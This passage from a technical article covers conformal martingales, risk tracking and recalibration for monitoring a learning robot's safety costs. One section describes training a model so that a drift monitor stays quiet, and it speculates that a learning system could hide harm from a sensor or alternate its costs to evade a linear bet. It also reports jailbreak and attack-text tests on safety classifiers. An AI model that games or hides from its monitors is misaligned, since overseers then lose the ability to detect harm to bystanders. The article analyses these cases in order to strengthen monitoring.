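where the weights are the same as for the corrected bound, scaled to add up to 1. The null hypothesis is that costs have changed only as these weights predict.

Suppose the next delivery goes through the market and has a cost of 12 seconds. Its ordinary p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, as before. With the route weights, the new cost and the one higher calibration cost each count for 1.8 out of a total of 21.6, so the p-value is (1.8 + 1.8θ)/21.6, which is between 0.08 and 0.17. The cost is less surprising now that the robot goes through the market so often. If market deliveries themselves become slower, the weighted p-values will also tend to be small, and the gambler can profit.

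Correct weights make each p-value uniform, but the gambler's bets are fair only if earlier p-values carry no information about the next one. Prinster and colleagues ensure this with a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that, given the unordered collection (or bag) of past observations, their order provides no further information about the next observation.

The first four versions of their paper left this condition out. They noticed the gap after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and the corrected version includes a counterexample. In it, two fair coin tosses set the first two costs to 0 or 1. If these costs differ, the third repeats the second. If they match, another fair toss sets the third. Each weighted p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12. A gambler who then bets that the third p-value will be small,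 with payoff 1.5 − p, can expect a profit of 8.3% even though the null hypothesis is true.

A learning policy could easily violate bag sufficiency. If the robot drives cautiously after an exceedance, its behavior depends on which delivery came last. The order of deliveries also generally matters if the robot adjusts its policy slightly after each one. If engineers instead retrain the policy from scratch each time, with a method that ignores the order of the data, the condition can hold.

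Another gap is that Prinster and colleagues, to save computation, freeze the calibration list in their implementation once the weighting begins. Later p-values therefore share the same calibration error, and their theorem directly covers only the first p-value after the weighting begins. They suggest either drawing a new calibration sample for every observation or assuming that the existing sample matches the old distribution perfectly, but neither is realistic for an operator with 19 deliveries.

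**Finding the cause.** WATCH runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs, such as the robot's routes. When its wealth passes a chosen level, a classifier learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and its predictions supply the weights. The two monitors together suggest what has changed:

| Monitor of inputs | Weighted monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The inputs changed, and the weights account for it |
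| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the weights to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

This diagnosis can be wrong if two things change at once. If the robot started visiting the market more often in the same week that pedestrians there began to walk closer to it, both monitors could raise an alarm. The table would then indicate only a change in routes.

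In the medical spending experiment, the weighted method made the intervals narrower after the change, kept coverage at about 90% and raised no alarm. Prinster and colleagues also tested an image classifier on artificially brightened photographs, averaging over five runs. With the mildest brightening and more than half of the photographs left clean, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale also stayed below its threshold at a medium level of brightening with 40% clean photographs, but raised an alarm at the highest level with 30%.

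The outcome depends on how well the classifier estimates the weights. In one synthetic example, a straight line could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, and logistic regression gave poor weights. Coverage rose well above its target, and the monitor raised an alarm. A neural network estimated the weights well enough to prevent this. Prinster and colleagues treat excessive coverage as a fault because it makes predictions less informative. An operator who cares only about safety could place one-sided bets on the weighted p-values instead.

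### Weights from logged action probabilities

When a robot chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, the operator can calculate the weights instead of estimating them. For each calibration delivery, the operator divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios together. If the surroundings respond to each action as before, the probabilities of those responses cancel out. The figures in this example are also original calculations.

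Even small ratios are a problem because they multiply. If the action at each of 50 steps is 1.1 times as likely, the delivery's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

Suppose the old policy kept to the direct path with probability 0.9 at each step, and the new one does so with probability 0.99. The old policy stayed on the path for all 50 steps in only 0.5% of deliveries, compared with 61% for the new one. With 19 calibration deliveries from the old policy, there is a 91% chance that none of them stayed on the path throughout, as most of the new policy's deliveries do.

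A typical old delivery left the path five times, which gives it a weight of about 0.0007. A new delivery with a weight of 117 therefore has nearly all the total weight, so its weighted p-value is almost equal to the random number θ. The p-value is still uniform under the null hypothesis, but it would look much the same if the robot had spent the whole delivery next to pedestrians. The corrected cost bound would also be infinite because the new delivery has nearly all the weight.

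Smaller policy updates reduce the problem. At a ratio of 1.01 per step, the weight after 50 steps is only 1.64. The operator could also weight deliveries by route instead of by every action, as in the market example. That works only if costs on each route have the same distribution under both policies.

### Tracking the exceedance rate

The operator can also make the exceedance rate itself the subject of the null hypothesis. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. For the robot, the loss could be 1 if a delivery exceeds the bound and 0 if it doesn't, so that the risk is the exceedance rate. The method has three steps:

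1. The operator uses a separate sample of old deliveries to compute an upper confidence limit for the old exceedance rate.
2. After each new delivery, she updates a lower confidence limit for the new rate. She uses a confidence sequence, whose limits hold at all times together with a chosen probability.
3. She raises an alarm when the lower limit for the new rate is higher than the upper limit for the old rate plus the tolerance.

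If each set of limits has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Losses must have a known maximum, so the operator can track exceedances, but she can track raw costs only if she caps them. She can also replace the old rate and tolerance with a fixed limit, such as 12%. The exceedance bet with payoffs of 1.67 and 0.91 is a simple test of this kind.

One of their experiments was close to the robot's problem because the loss was a failure of coverage. They gave an image classifier a procedure for listing possible labels, meant to miss the right one at most 10% of the time. They used 1,000 images to set up the procedure and another 1,000 to estimate its error rate, then added fog to new images at three levels. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the densest fog consistently led to an alarm.

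When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits, shifting the digit's position was the only change that consistently and seriously reduced the classifier's accuracy, even though it looked the least harmful to people.

If the risk changes over time, the method tests its average since monitoring began, so a robot's long good record can mask a recent deterioration. Suppose the exceedance rate is 10% for 1,000 deliveries and then jumps to 30%. The average doesn't pass 15% until 333 deliveries later, so even an operator who knew the true rates would have to wait that long for the null hypothesis to become false. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses the average since monitoring began.

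Starting a new test at every delivery removes the old record from the calculation. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this option, which controls the average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

**Models that keep learning.** *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends risk tracking to classifiers that update themselves during use. It compares the average risk of all the successive versions, each on the data it handled, with the risk of the original model. The guarantee holds for any updating method and any change in the data's distribution, but it assumes that successive observations are independent. This setting is closer to a learning robot than any of the fixed-model experiments.

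The paper's classifiers adapt without seeing the correct labels, so the monitor can't observe their losses. Instead, it uses the model's uncertainty to estimate a lower limit on the risk. This works if high uncertainty doesn't give too many more false warnings on new data than on old data. The condition usually held in the paper's experiments, but checking it requires the missing labels. An operator with a distance sensor doesn't need this assumption because they can measure the loss on each delivery.

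On severely corrupted photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised none on satellite images taken over several years, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance of 5 percentage points. In another test, a model was set to learn so fast that it soon gave every image the same label. The monitor detected this too, even though the uncertainty values came from the failing model.

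Schirmer and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 20%. They warn that detection delays may still be too long where a late alarm is much worse than a false one, and suggest controlling the average run length instead.

### Which test is faster

Prinster and colleagues compared conformal martingales with risk tracking after harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The table gives the average delay in observations over 200 runs for ordinary prediction intervals. The first two methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the other two had an average run length of 20,000.

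| Data | Conformal martingale | Risk tracking | Conformal Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

Conformal martingales detected the change more than three times as fast as risk tracking when the false-alarm guarantee covered all time. With a limit on average run length instead, they were only slightly faster on the medical data and no faster on the bicycle data. Risk tracking was at its most sensitive in these comparisons because the tolerance was zero.

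A conformal martingale uses the rank of every prediction error, whereas this risk tracker used only whether each outcome fell outside its interval. The tracker also needed a separate sample to estimate the old error rate. With few calibration deliveries, the uncertainty in that rate can be larger than the change. If 10 of 100 old deliveries exceeded the bound, the 97.5% upper confidence limit for the old rate is 17.6%. The operator could then raise an alarm only if she was confident that the new rate was above 17.6%, even if she tolerated no increase.

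Based on the earlier calculation, a bet on exceedances is the better choice for changes concentrated among the highest costs. Risk tracking also uses a fixed reference, so new costs can't make the change look normal. But the main reason to use it is that its alarms indicate harmful change, which is what the operator wants to detect.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Can it respond to lower costs? | Can it respond to higher costs that stay within the bound? |
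|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal martingale | The costs are exchangeable | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided linear bet | High costs have not become more common | Only if they later rise again | Yes |
| Exceedance bet with a 12% limit | No delivery has more than a 12% chance of exceeding the bound | No | No |
| Weighted conformal martingale | Costs changed only as the weights predict | Yes, if the weights don't predict it | Yes, if the weights don't predict it |
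| Risk tracking of exceedances | The exceedance rate has not risen by more than the tolerance | No | No |

The operator could run the standard martingale as an early warning and stop the robot when the exceedance bet raises an alarm. If only the standard martingale raised an alarm, she would check the recent costs, which might have fallen.

### What the absence of an alarm means

Even the ideal exceedance bet takes about 245 deliveries to detect a rise to 15%, so 50 deliveries without an alarm don't show that the bound still works.

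The exceedance count isn't much more reassuring. Suppose five of the 50 deliveries exceeded the bound, exactly the promised 10%. A robot with a true rate of 15% would have five or fewer exceedances 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would have that few about 5% of the time.

To get evidence that the bound works, the operator has to reverse the bet. Her null hypothesis is now that every delivery has at least a 15% chance of exceeding the bound, and the gambler bets that exceedances are rarer. If she expects a rate of 10%, the payoffs are 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 for an exceedance and 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 otherwise. By the same kind of idealised calculation as before, if the true rate is 10%, she needs about 275 deliveries to reach a wealth of 20, or about 82 if she only wants to rule out rates of 20% or more.

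For a policy that keeps learning, even this result is evidence only that at least one delivery had less than a 15% chance of exceeding the bound. That delivery may have been in January, and the chance may have risen to 15% or more by March. The operator would need a confidence sequence to make a claim about the average rate, and neither method guarantees anything about the policy after its next update.

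### Training a model to keep the monitor quiet

A martingale can also stay low because somebody trained the model to keep it low. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) does this to help models handle unfamiliar conditions. If the lighting or background changes while engineers collect training data, a model that represents all the data in the same way has probably learned to ignore those changes.

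One method adds a penalty to the model's usual training loss, proportional to the average value of a conformal martingale computed from the model's internal features. Training requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model, but the ranks used to compute the martingale change in jumps, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block into a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after every 100 demonstrations. The martingale rose sharply after the first change when computed from the raw images or from the features of an ordinarily trained model, but stayed low when computed from features learned with the proposed method. The robot trained with that method still placed the block well under much larger colour changes, while the ordinary model became much less accurate.

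He also tested digit images whose colour matched the label 90% of the time in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half and 10% in the test data. An ordinary model relied on colour and did poorly on the test data. The new method performed about as well as one that was given the point where the training data changed.

The martingale stayed low even though the colours of the table had changed, so the absence of an alarm was evidence about the features, not about the robot's surroundings. If an operator ranked deliveries by the robot's own estimate of their danger, similar training could make those estimates look stable without making the deliveries any safer. It is better to rank them by readings from a distance sensor outside the robot's control, because the robot then has to keep the measured costs stable. It could still do so by passing people where the sensor can't see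 them. These are possible consequences of the method, but Majumdar did not test safety costs or a model that conceals harm.

Majumdar acknowledges that features that look unchanged in training may not look unchanged in later use. His table colours varied only in their blue and green components, so a model could learn to ignore those and still respond to red. He also notes that a different detector may still catch features trained against the first, which gives the operator a good reason to use more than one kind of bet.

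For example, a learner penalized for every alarm from a linear bet could alternate between very costly and very cheap deliveries. The linear bet would lose money on each pair and never raise an alarm, even though half the deliveries would exceed the bound. An exceedance bet with payoffs of 2 and 0.89 would raise an alarm at the eleventh delivery.

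## Whether recalibration after an alarm restores the guarantee

An alarm gives the operator evidence that costs have changed, but it doesn't give her a new bound. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package in which the martingale only accumulates evidence, and users decide whether to retrain or recalibrate. In 2021, Vovk and colleagues proposed using conformal martingales to decide when to retrain a predictor, but they left the retraining itself to later research. The operator's simplest response is to recalibrate by running new deliveries under the current policy and applying the same recipe as before to their costs.

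### The argument for recovery

The case for trusting the new bound goes like this:

1. The monitor raises an alarm after costs change.
2. The operator then runs m fresh deliveries, all under one policy.
3. Her decision to use these deliveries does not depend on their costs.
4. The next delivery is exchangeable with them.
5. By the rank argument, the next delivery's cost therefore stays within the new bound with probability at least 1 − β.

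The first premise can fail without anyone noticing. With 19 calibration deliveries and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the shift could be detected at most 29% of the time. When it goes undetected, the operator never recalibrates and keeps using a bound whose coverage has dropped to 85%. A false alarm does less damage because it only wastes m deliveries, and the new bound is as valid as the old one was.

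If the policy stays frozen and the environment is stable, the fourth premise follows from the second. Each new cost has the distribution F(π), whatever happened earlier, so the m fresh costs and the next one are i.i.d. given the history that led to the alarm. The timing of the alarm therefore cannot bias the new bound.

Continued learning breaks the fourth premise. Suppose the average cost keeps rising by 0.01 standard deviations per delivery while the operator recalibrates. By a rough calculation with normally distributed costs, a 90% bound from 19 fresh deliveries covers the next one about 88% of the time. A bound from 99 deliveries covers it only about 80% of the time, because its oldest costs are further out of date. If the drift continues for another 100 deliveries, the coverage of the 19-delivery bound falls to about 60%. If the policy is frozen only during recalibration, the first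 update afterwards can still invalidate the new bound.

The fresh deliveries must also resemble the later ones in every other way that affects cost. If staff walk beside the robot during recalibration, pedestrians may keep further away than usual. *No Free Lunch in Few-Step Flow Matching for Conformal Prediction* (*Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications*, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in generative models that produce samples in a chosen number of steps. When calibration used 50 steps and deployment used one, coverage fell from 90% to 48%, and to 11% on the hardest task, with no error signal.

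At 20 deliveries a day, 19 fresh deliveries arrive within a single day, so they may include none from a market day. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how much the mix of data can matter. It describes a monitor for the scores of a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from five different sources. The operator can make her sample more representative by spreading the fresh deliveries over several weeks, but she then goes longer without a bound.

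The third premise fails if the operator chooses which data to keep after seeing the costs. Suppose she runs 19 fresh deliveries and discards the two costliest as outliers. Under the recipe, the bound is then the highest of the remaining 17 costs, which was the 17th smallest of the original 19, so coverage is 17/20, or 85%. If she instead runs two batches of 19 and keeps the lower bound, coverage is about 86%. She can avoid both errors by fixing m and the exclusion rules before she sees any costs.

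### Why the deliveries before the alarm are a biased sample

By the time of the alarm, the operator usually has some deliveries from the new policy. Calibrating on them would save time, but their costs determined when the alarm went off, so they may not be exchangeable with later deliveries.

Suppose the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 3 when a delivery exceeds the bound and by 7/9 when it doesn't, and the alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 20. The delivery that sets off the alarm must then exceed the bound, and the time of the alarm determines how many deliveries have exceeded it so far. An alarm at the ninth delivery means exactly four of the nine did, or 44%, and an alarm at the fortieth means exactly ten did, or 25%. These counts are the same whatever the true exceedance rate is, so the same policy looks worse after an early alarm than after a late one.

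A bound calibrated on deliveries that look worse than usual tends to be too high, which is wasteful but safe. After an alarm from a bet on falling costs, the bound can be too low. Suppose nothing has changed, but nine deliveries in a row happen to cost less than the old median and set off an alarm. A 90% bound from these nine is their highest cost, which is below the median. On average it would cover only 45% of later deliveries.

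The operator can reuse these deliveries, discard them, or estimate when the change happened and keep what follows. Reusing them is fastest, but it violates the third premise. If she takes the last m deliveries, some may also come from before the change. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, a 90% bound computed from a long list covers about 87% of new deliveries if a quarter of the list predates the change, and 83% if half of it does. These figures do not include the effect of selection by the alarm.

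If she discards them and starts again, the rank argument works without any correction, but she has no valid bound for the next m deliveries.

The CUSUM statistic already gives an estimate of the change time. It is the largest ratio of current to past wealth, so the estimated change comes right after past wealth was lowest. In the worked example of ten deliveries, the linear bet's wealth was lowest after delivery 23, at 0.56, so the estimate correctly places the change just before delivery 24. The margin was small, since wealth had been 0.58 after delivery 21. Keeping deliveries 24 to 29 would give the operator only six costs, too few for a finite 90% bound.

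This estimate adds its own bias. It selects the stretch on which the gambler made the most money, so the gambler always profited on the first delivery it keeps. If the gambler bet on rising costs, that delivery was costly.

Newer methods give a range of possible change times instead of a single estimate. In *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) construct confidence sets for the change time from the data up to the alarm. Their method works with any detector and makes no assumption about the distribution after the change. They call the problem "largely unexplored".

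*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) also does not require knowing the distribution before the change. For each candidate time t, the method accumulates evidence against a change at t and keeps t if the evidence stays below a threshold. For 90% confidence, the threshold is 10 divided by the probability that an unchanged stream would reach episode t without an earlier alarm. If the detector's false-alarm probability is at most 5%, this probability is at least 0.95, so a threshold of 10.6 is high enough. If the alarm does not come before the change, the set of kept candidates contains the true change time with probability at least 90%.

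The operator could keep only the deliveries after the latest time in such a range, and she would rarely include deliveries from before the change. But the guarantee covers the change time, not the costs she keeps, and those costs are still selected by the alarm.

Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a loss of exchangeability, and keeping the data more recent than that point. They did not test this idea. A backward martingale also has a detection delay, so it would continue some way into the old data before raising an alarm. A reasonable compromise is to use the estimated change time for a provisional bound, without a guarantee, and to replace that bound once m fresh deliveries are complete.

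### How many fresh episodes a new bound needs

As with the original bound, k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − β)⌉ must be at most m, so m must be at least 1/β − 1. A 90% bound therefore needs at least 9 fresh episodes, a 95% bound needs 19 and a 99% bound needs 99.

A small list also makes the result a matter of luck. Once the operator has computed a bound, its coverage is a fixed number that she doesn't know. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states its distribution over calibration samples. For i.i.d. costs without ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k. The mean is k/(m + 1), which is the usual guarantee, and the variance is

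k(m + 1 − k) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)).

The table applies this to a 90% bound.

| Fresh episodes | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 19 | 6.5 points | 8% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 0.3% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | almost none |

Going from 9 to 19 deliveries helps less than going from 19 to 99, but 99 deliveries take five days at 20 a day. The robot also has to make them under the policy that set off the alarm. If 30% of its deliveries exceed the old bound, 19 new deliveries will include about four more exceedances than the operator would normally accept, and 99 will include about 20 more.

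If the environment hasn't changed, the operator could restore the old policy and reuse the original calibration deliveries, which are again a fair comparison, instead of collecting new ones. This works best after a large policy change, which would set off an alarm with almost any calibration list. After a false alarm, the old bound is more likely than usual to be too low, because false alarms are more likely when the calibration deliveries happened to be unusually cheap.

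### A full cycle of change and recalibration

Suppose engineers update the policy every L deliveries and keep it frozen in between. Each update raises costs, the alarm comes D deliveries later, and recalibration takes another m. For the first D deliveries, the operator trusts a bound that no longer holds. For the next m, she knows that she has none. Only the remaining L − D − m have a valid bound, so the valid share is

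1 − (D + m)/L,

which reaches zero when L = D + m.

The delay was about 60 deliveries with the invented costs from earlier and γ = 10,000, and the next table uses that figure. The last two columns show what happens if the operator ignores the monitor and recalibrates after every update.

| Deliveries between updates, L | Alarm, m = 19 | Alarm, m = 99 | Every update, m = 19 | Every update, m = 99 |
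|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| 100 | 21% | 0% | 81% | 1% |
| 250 | 68% | 36% | 92% | 60% |
| 500 | 84% | 68% | 96% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 92% | 99% | 95% |

If every update raises costs and the operator knows when updates happen, waiting for an alarm only delays recalibration. The monitor is useful when most updates are harmless, because the old bound stays valid after them and she can skip the recalibration. If a share h of updates raise costs, the alarm rule leaves h(D + m) deliveries per update without a valid bound, compared with m for automatic recalibration. The alarm rule is therefore better when h is below m/(D + m), which is 24% for m = 19 and 62% for m = 99. The monitor can also detect changes missing from the update log, such as the café's new tables.

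These figures overstate how well the alarm rule works when updates are frequent, because the delay of 60 assumes a long list of deliveries from before the change. With L = 100, the operator has only 40 deliveries between an alarm and the next update, including those she uses for recalibration. By the earlier approximation, she needs about 100 unchanged deliveries before a typical gambler can detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. She would probably miss an update that caused such a shift, and the next one would arrive before she had recalibrated. However, D is an average, so in some cycles an early alarm would leave her a few deliveries under a valid bound even when L is below D + m.

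If the robot learns after every delivery, L is 1 and this recipe gives no delivery a bound with a full guarantee. The operator then has to slow the learning, correct for each update with weights or margins, or accept a different kind of guarantee.

### Adjusting the bound after every delivery

Adaptive conformal inference offers such a guarantee, and it needs neither an alarm nor a frozen policy. The operator replaces the fixed miscoverage level β with a level β_t that changes after each delivery:

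β_(t+1) = β_t + η(β − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the delivery exceeded its bound and 0 if it didn't, and η is a step size. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an exceedance lowers the level by 0.045, which raises later bounds. A delivery within its bound raises the level by 0.005.

Say the operator starts at 0.1 and uses a list of 19 calibration costs. The bound is infinite whenever the level is below 0.05, and a delivery can't exceed an infinite bound. The level can therefore never fall below 0.05 − 0.045 = 0.005. Adding up all the steps shows that the number of exceedances in N deliveries is at most

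0.1N + 1.9.

This calculation requires no assumption about costs, so it holds however the policy learns. *Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2024) likewise describes the guarantee for non-exchangeable data as a guarantee on the error rate.

But if an update makes every delivery cost more than the highest of the 19 calibration costs, and the operator keeps using the old list, the method soon settles into the useless pattern described earlier. It repeatedly gives nine infinite bounds, then a finite one that the tenth delivery's cost exceeds.

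Adding recent costs to the list makes the bounds more informative and can work well in practice. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Full-Scale Plant pH Forecasting under Process Drift* (2026) tested several methods on records from four units at a semiconductor factory's wastewater plant. Fixed and weighted intervals covered too few outcomes after conditions changed. Online methods, including adaptive conformal inference, came close to the 90% coverage target with moderately wider intervals. The forecasting model came from one unit, and the plant caused the drift, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform with a policy that changes its own costs.

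For someone who meets the robot on its next delivery, a bound for each episode limits the chance that that delivery goes badly. The adaptive guarantee bounds the average rate of exceedances over the whole record, so a long quiet period can offset a run of bad deliveries. Park's *Distribution-Free Adaptive Modulation and Coding via Online Conformal Inference under Non-Stationary Fading* applies adaptive conformal inference to radio links and also bounds an average over time. Its bound includes a penalty that depends on the channel's mixing time, which is roughly how long the channel's earlier state continues to affect it.

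Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, judge a method by its cumulative regret given the training data, which is a stricter standard than average coverage over time. A method that alternates between infinite and impossibly low bounds should do badly by this standard. Their algorithm uses drift detection to decide when to update the calibration set, and they study both abrupt changes and smooth drift. However, they assume that observations are independent, and a robot that chooses its next policy in response to past costs can violate this assumption.

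### Experiments on adapting after an alarm

In their wine experiments, Vovk and colleagues studied when to retrain a model. They measured delays and false alarms but not the error or coverage of a retrained model. The original models predicted the quality of white wines with a mean absolute error of about 0.45 and did significantly worse on red wines. The researchers used the alarms in two retraining schedules, each with three martingales trained on different parts of the data. Under the variable schedule, the operator retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100 or two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach the model's target lifespan. Under the fixed schedule, the operator retrains on a date planned in advance, and earlier only if two of the martingales reach 100 or two of the three CUSUM statistics reach a threshold found by simulation.

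They also advise adding new observations in shuffled batches, so that irrelevant patterns in their order don't set off the alarm. Shuffling each week of a robot's deliveries would hide short spells of rain, but also any learning within the week.

Two papers from 2026 use conformal martingales for radio link adaptation, in which a transmitter decides how much data to pack into its signal. If it packs in too much, the receiver loses blocks of data. *Finite-Sample-Corrected Conformal Test Martingales for Wireless Link Adaptation* corrects the bets for calibration error with the same inequality that the conditional test uses. A simulated replay illustrates how the corrected martingale could feed into alarms and retraining decisions. The paper's theorem limits the growth of wealth only when nothing has changed, so it does not guarantee coverage after retraining.

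*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for 5G Link Adaptation under Distribution Shift* (2026) continuously adjusts the significance level instead of using an alarm. A smooth, bounded function sets this level from the martingale's wealth, and the transmitter uses it to keep block errors within a 10% limit. On real records, this brought the error rate back within the limit. The method did as well as methods that count errors and, unlike them, returned to its normal setting after a temporary drift ended.

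Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the robot's problem, because the system acts on its predictions and is worse off when they are wrong. But the changes came from the radio channel, not a learning policy. The result also concerns an observed error rate, which is weaker than a guarantee for the next transmission.

*Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM* (Grava and Vrins, 2026) tests the whole sequence of raising an alarm, estimating when the change happened and refitting the predictor. The predictor is a linear regression that learns after every observation. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the paper's method, Lean-ONS, refits the regression on the data since the estimated change and then lets it continue learning.

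Each simulation run had 2,000 observations with one abrupt change in the middle, and results were averaged over 500 runs. The table compares Lean-ONS with an oracle that knows the true change time and with learners that never reset.

| Method | Mean squared error after the change | Mean squared error in the first 100 observations after it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.62 | 3.85 |
| Lean-ONS | 1.20 | 9.67 |
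| Passive-aggressive regression | 1.47 | 9.25 |
| Online gradient descent | 1.49 | 11.78 |
| Same learner without a detector | 74.23 | 134.66 |

The refit removed most of the damage, but the error was still about twice the oracle's. Grava and Vrins also tested Lean-ONS on the kind of change they had tuned it for, which gave it an advantage, though they tuned the other methods the same way. They report squared error, not coverage, and a predictor can be accurate on average while its error bounds are wrong.

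The predictor in Grava and Vrins's experiment keeps learning, as a learning robot's would, so its errors are not exchangeable even before the change. Grava and Vrins acknowledge that this undermines the false-alarm guarantee, and they suggest comparing new errors with a fixed calibration set. That would keep recent errors out of the reference list, but it wouldn't make a changing predictor's errors exchangeable.

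Leong directly measured the coverage of a reweighting method for safety classifiers. After an alarm, the method weights each old calibration example by how common similar examples have become, then recomputes the prediction sets without new labels. Target coverage was 90%, and each result used 300 calibration examples and 200 test examples. In one test, another language model had paraphrased harmful prompts, and in a second, an attack algorithm had added text designed to fool a classifier.

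| Classifier | Paraphrases, before weighting | Paraphrases, after | Attack text, before weighting | Attack text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5% | 37.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard | 17.5% | 19.0% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0% | 19.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

Only DeBERTa recovered much of its coverage on paraphrases, and it still fell well short of the target. A logistic regression estimated the weights by classifying examples as old or new from hundreds or thousands of internal features. For the other three models, it separated the two groups perfectly, so every old example received the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Because these weights were equal, they did not change the old examples' influence relative to one another.

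Even the small improvements may come from larger prediction sets rather than from adaptation. The new example always had a weight of 1, ten times that of each old one, which raised the effective quantile from 90.3% to 93.0%. This enlarges the sets whether or not the weights contain any information.

Reducing the features to 32 dimensions helped on real jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety rules. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. Leong did not test this on the other shifts. On the same prompts, DeBERTa's coverage with the original features rose from 82.5% to 98.5%, well above the target, but Leong did not measure how large the prediction sets had become.

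The experiment was a hard test of weighting because all calibration examples were harmless and all examples after the shift were harmful. The labels therefore changed along with the prompts, and weights based only on the prompts cannot be expected to correct for that. An operator with a distance sensor is better off because she can measure new costs and calibrate on those. Leong also tested the detector and the adaptation separately, so the results don't reflect the alarm's timing. The classifiers were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they kept learning.

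Recalibration can restore coverage and still leave the operator with a bound too high to be useful. *Conformal Repair on a Budget* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure. It compares five responses to a shift in simulated linear regressions, from doing nothing to refitting the model, and picks the one that needs the fewest resources among those that meet limits on both coverage and interval width. Recalibration or a simple bias correction was often enough. Large changes in slope required a refit, and when the noise had grown too much, no response met the width limit.

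If a bad update raised the robot's bound from 11 seconds to 40, recalibrating on fresh deliveries could make the 40-second bound valid, but people on the pavement would be no safer. The operator would have to change the policy to make them safer, then calibrate again because the 40-second bound was calibrated on the old policy.
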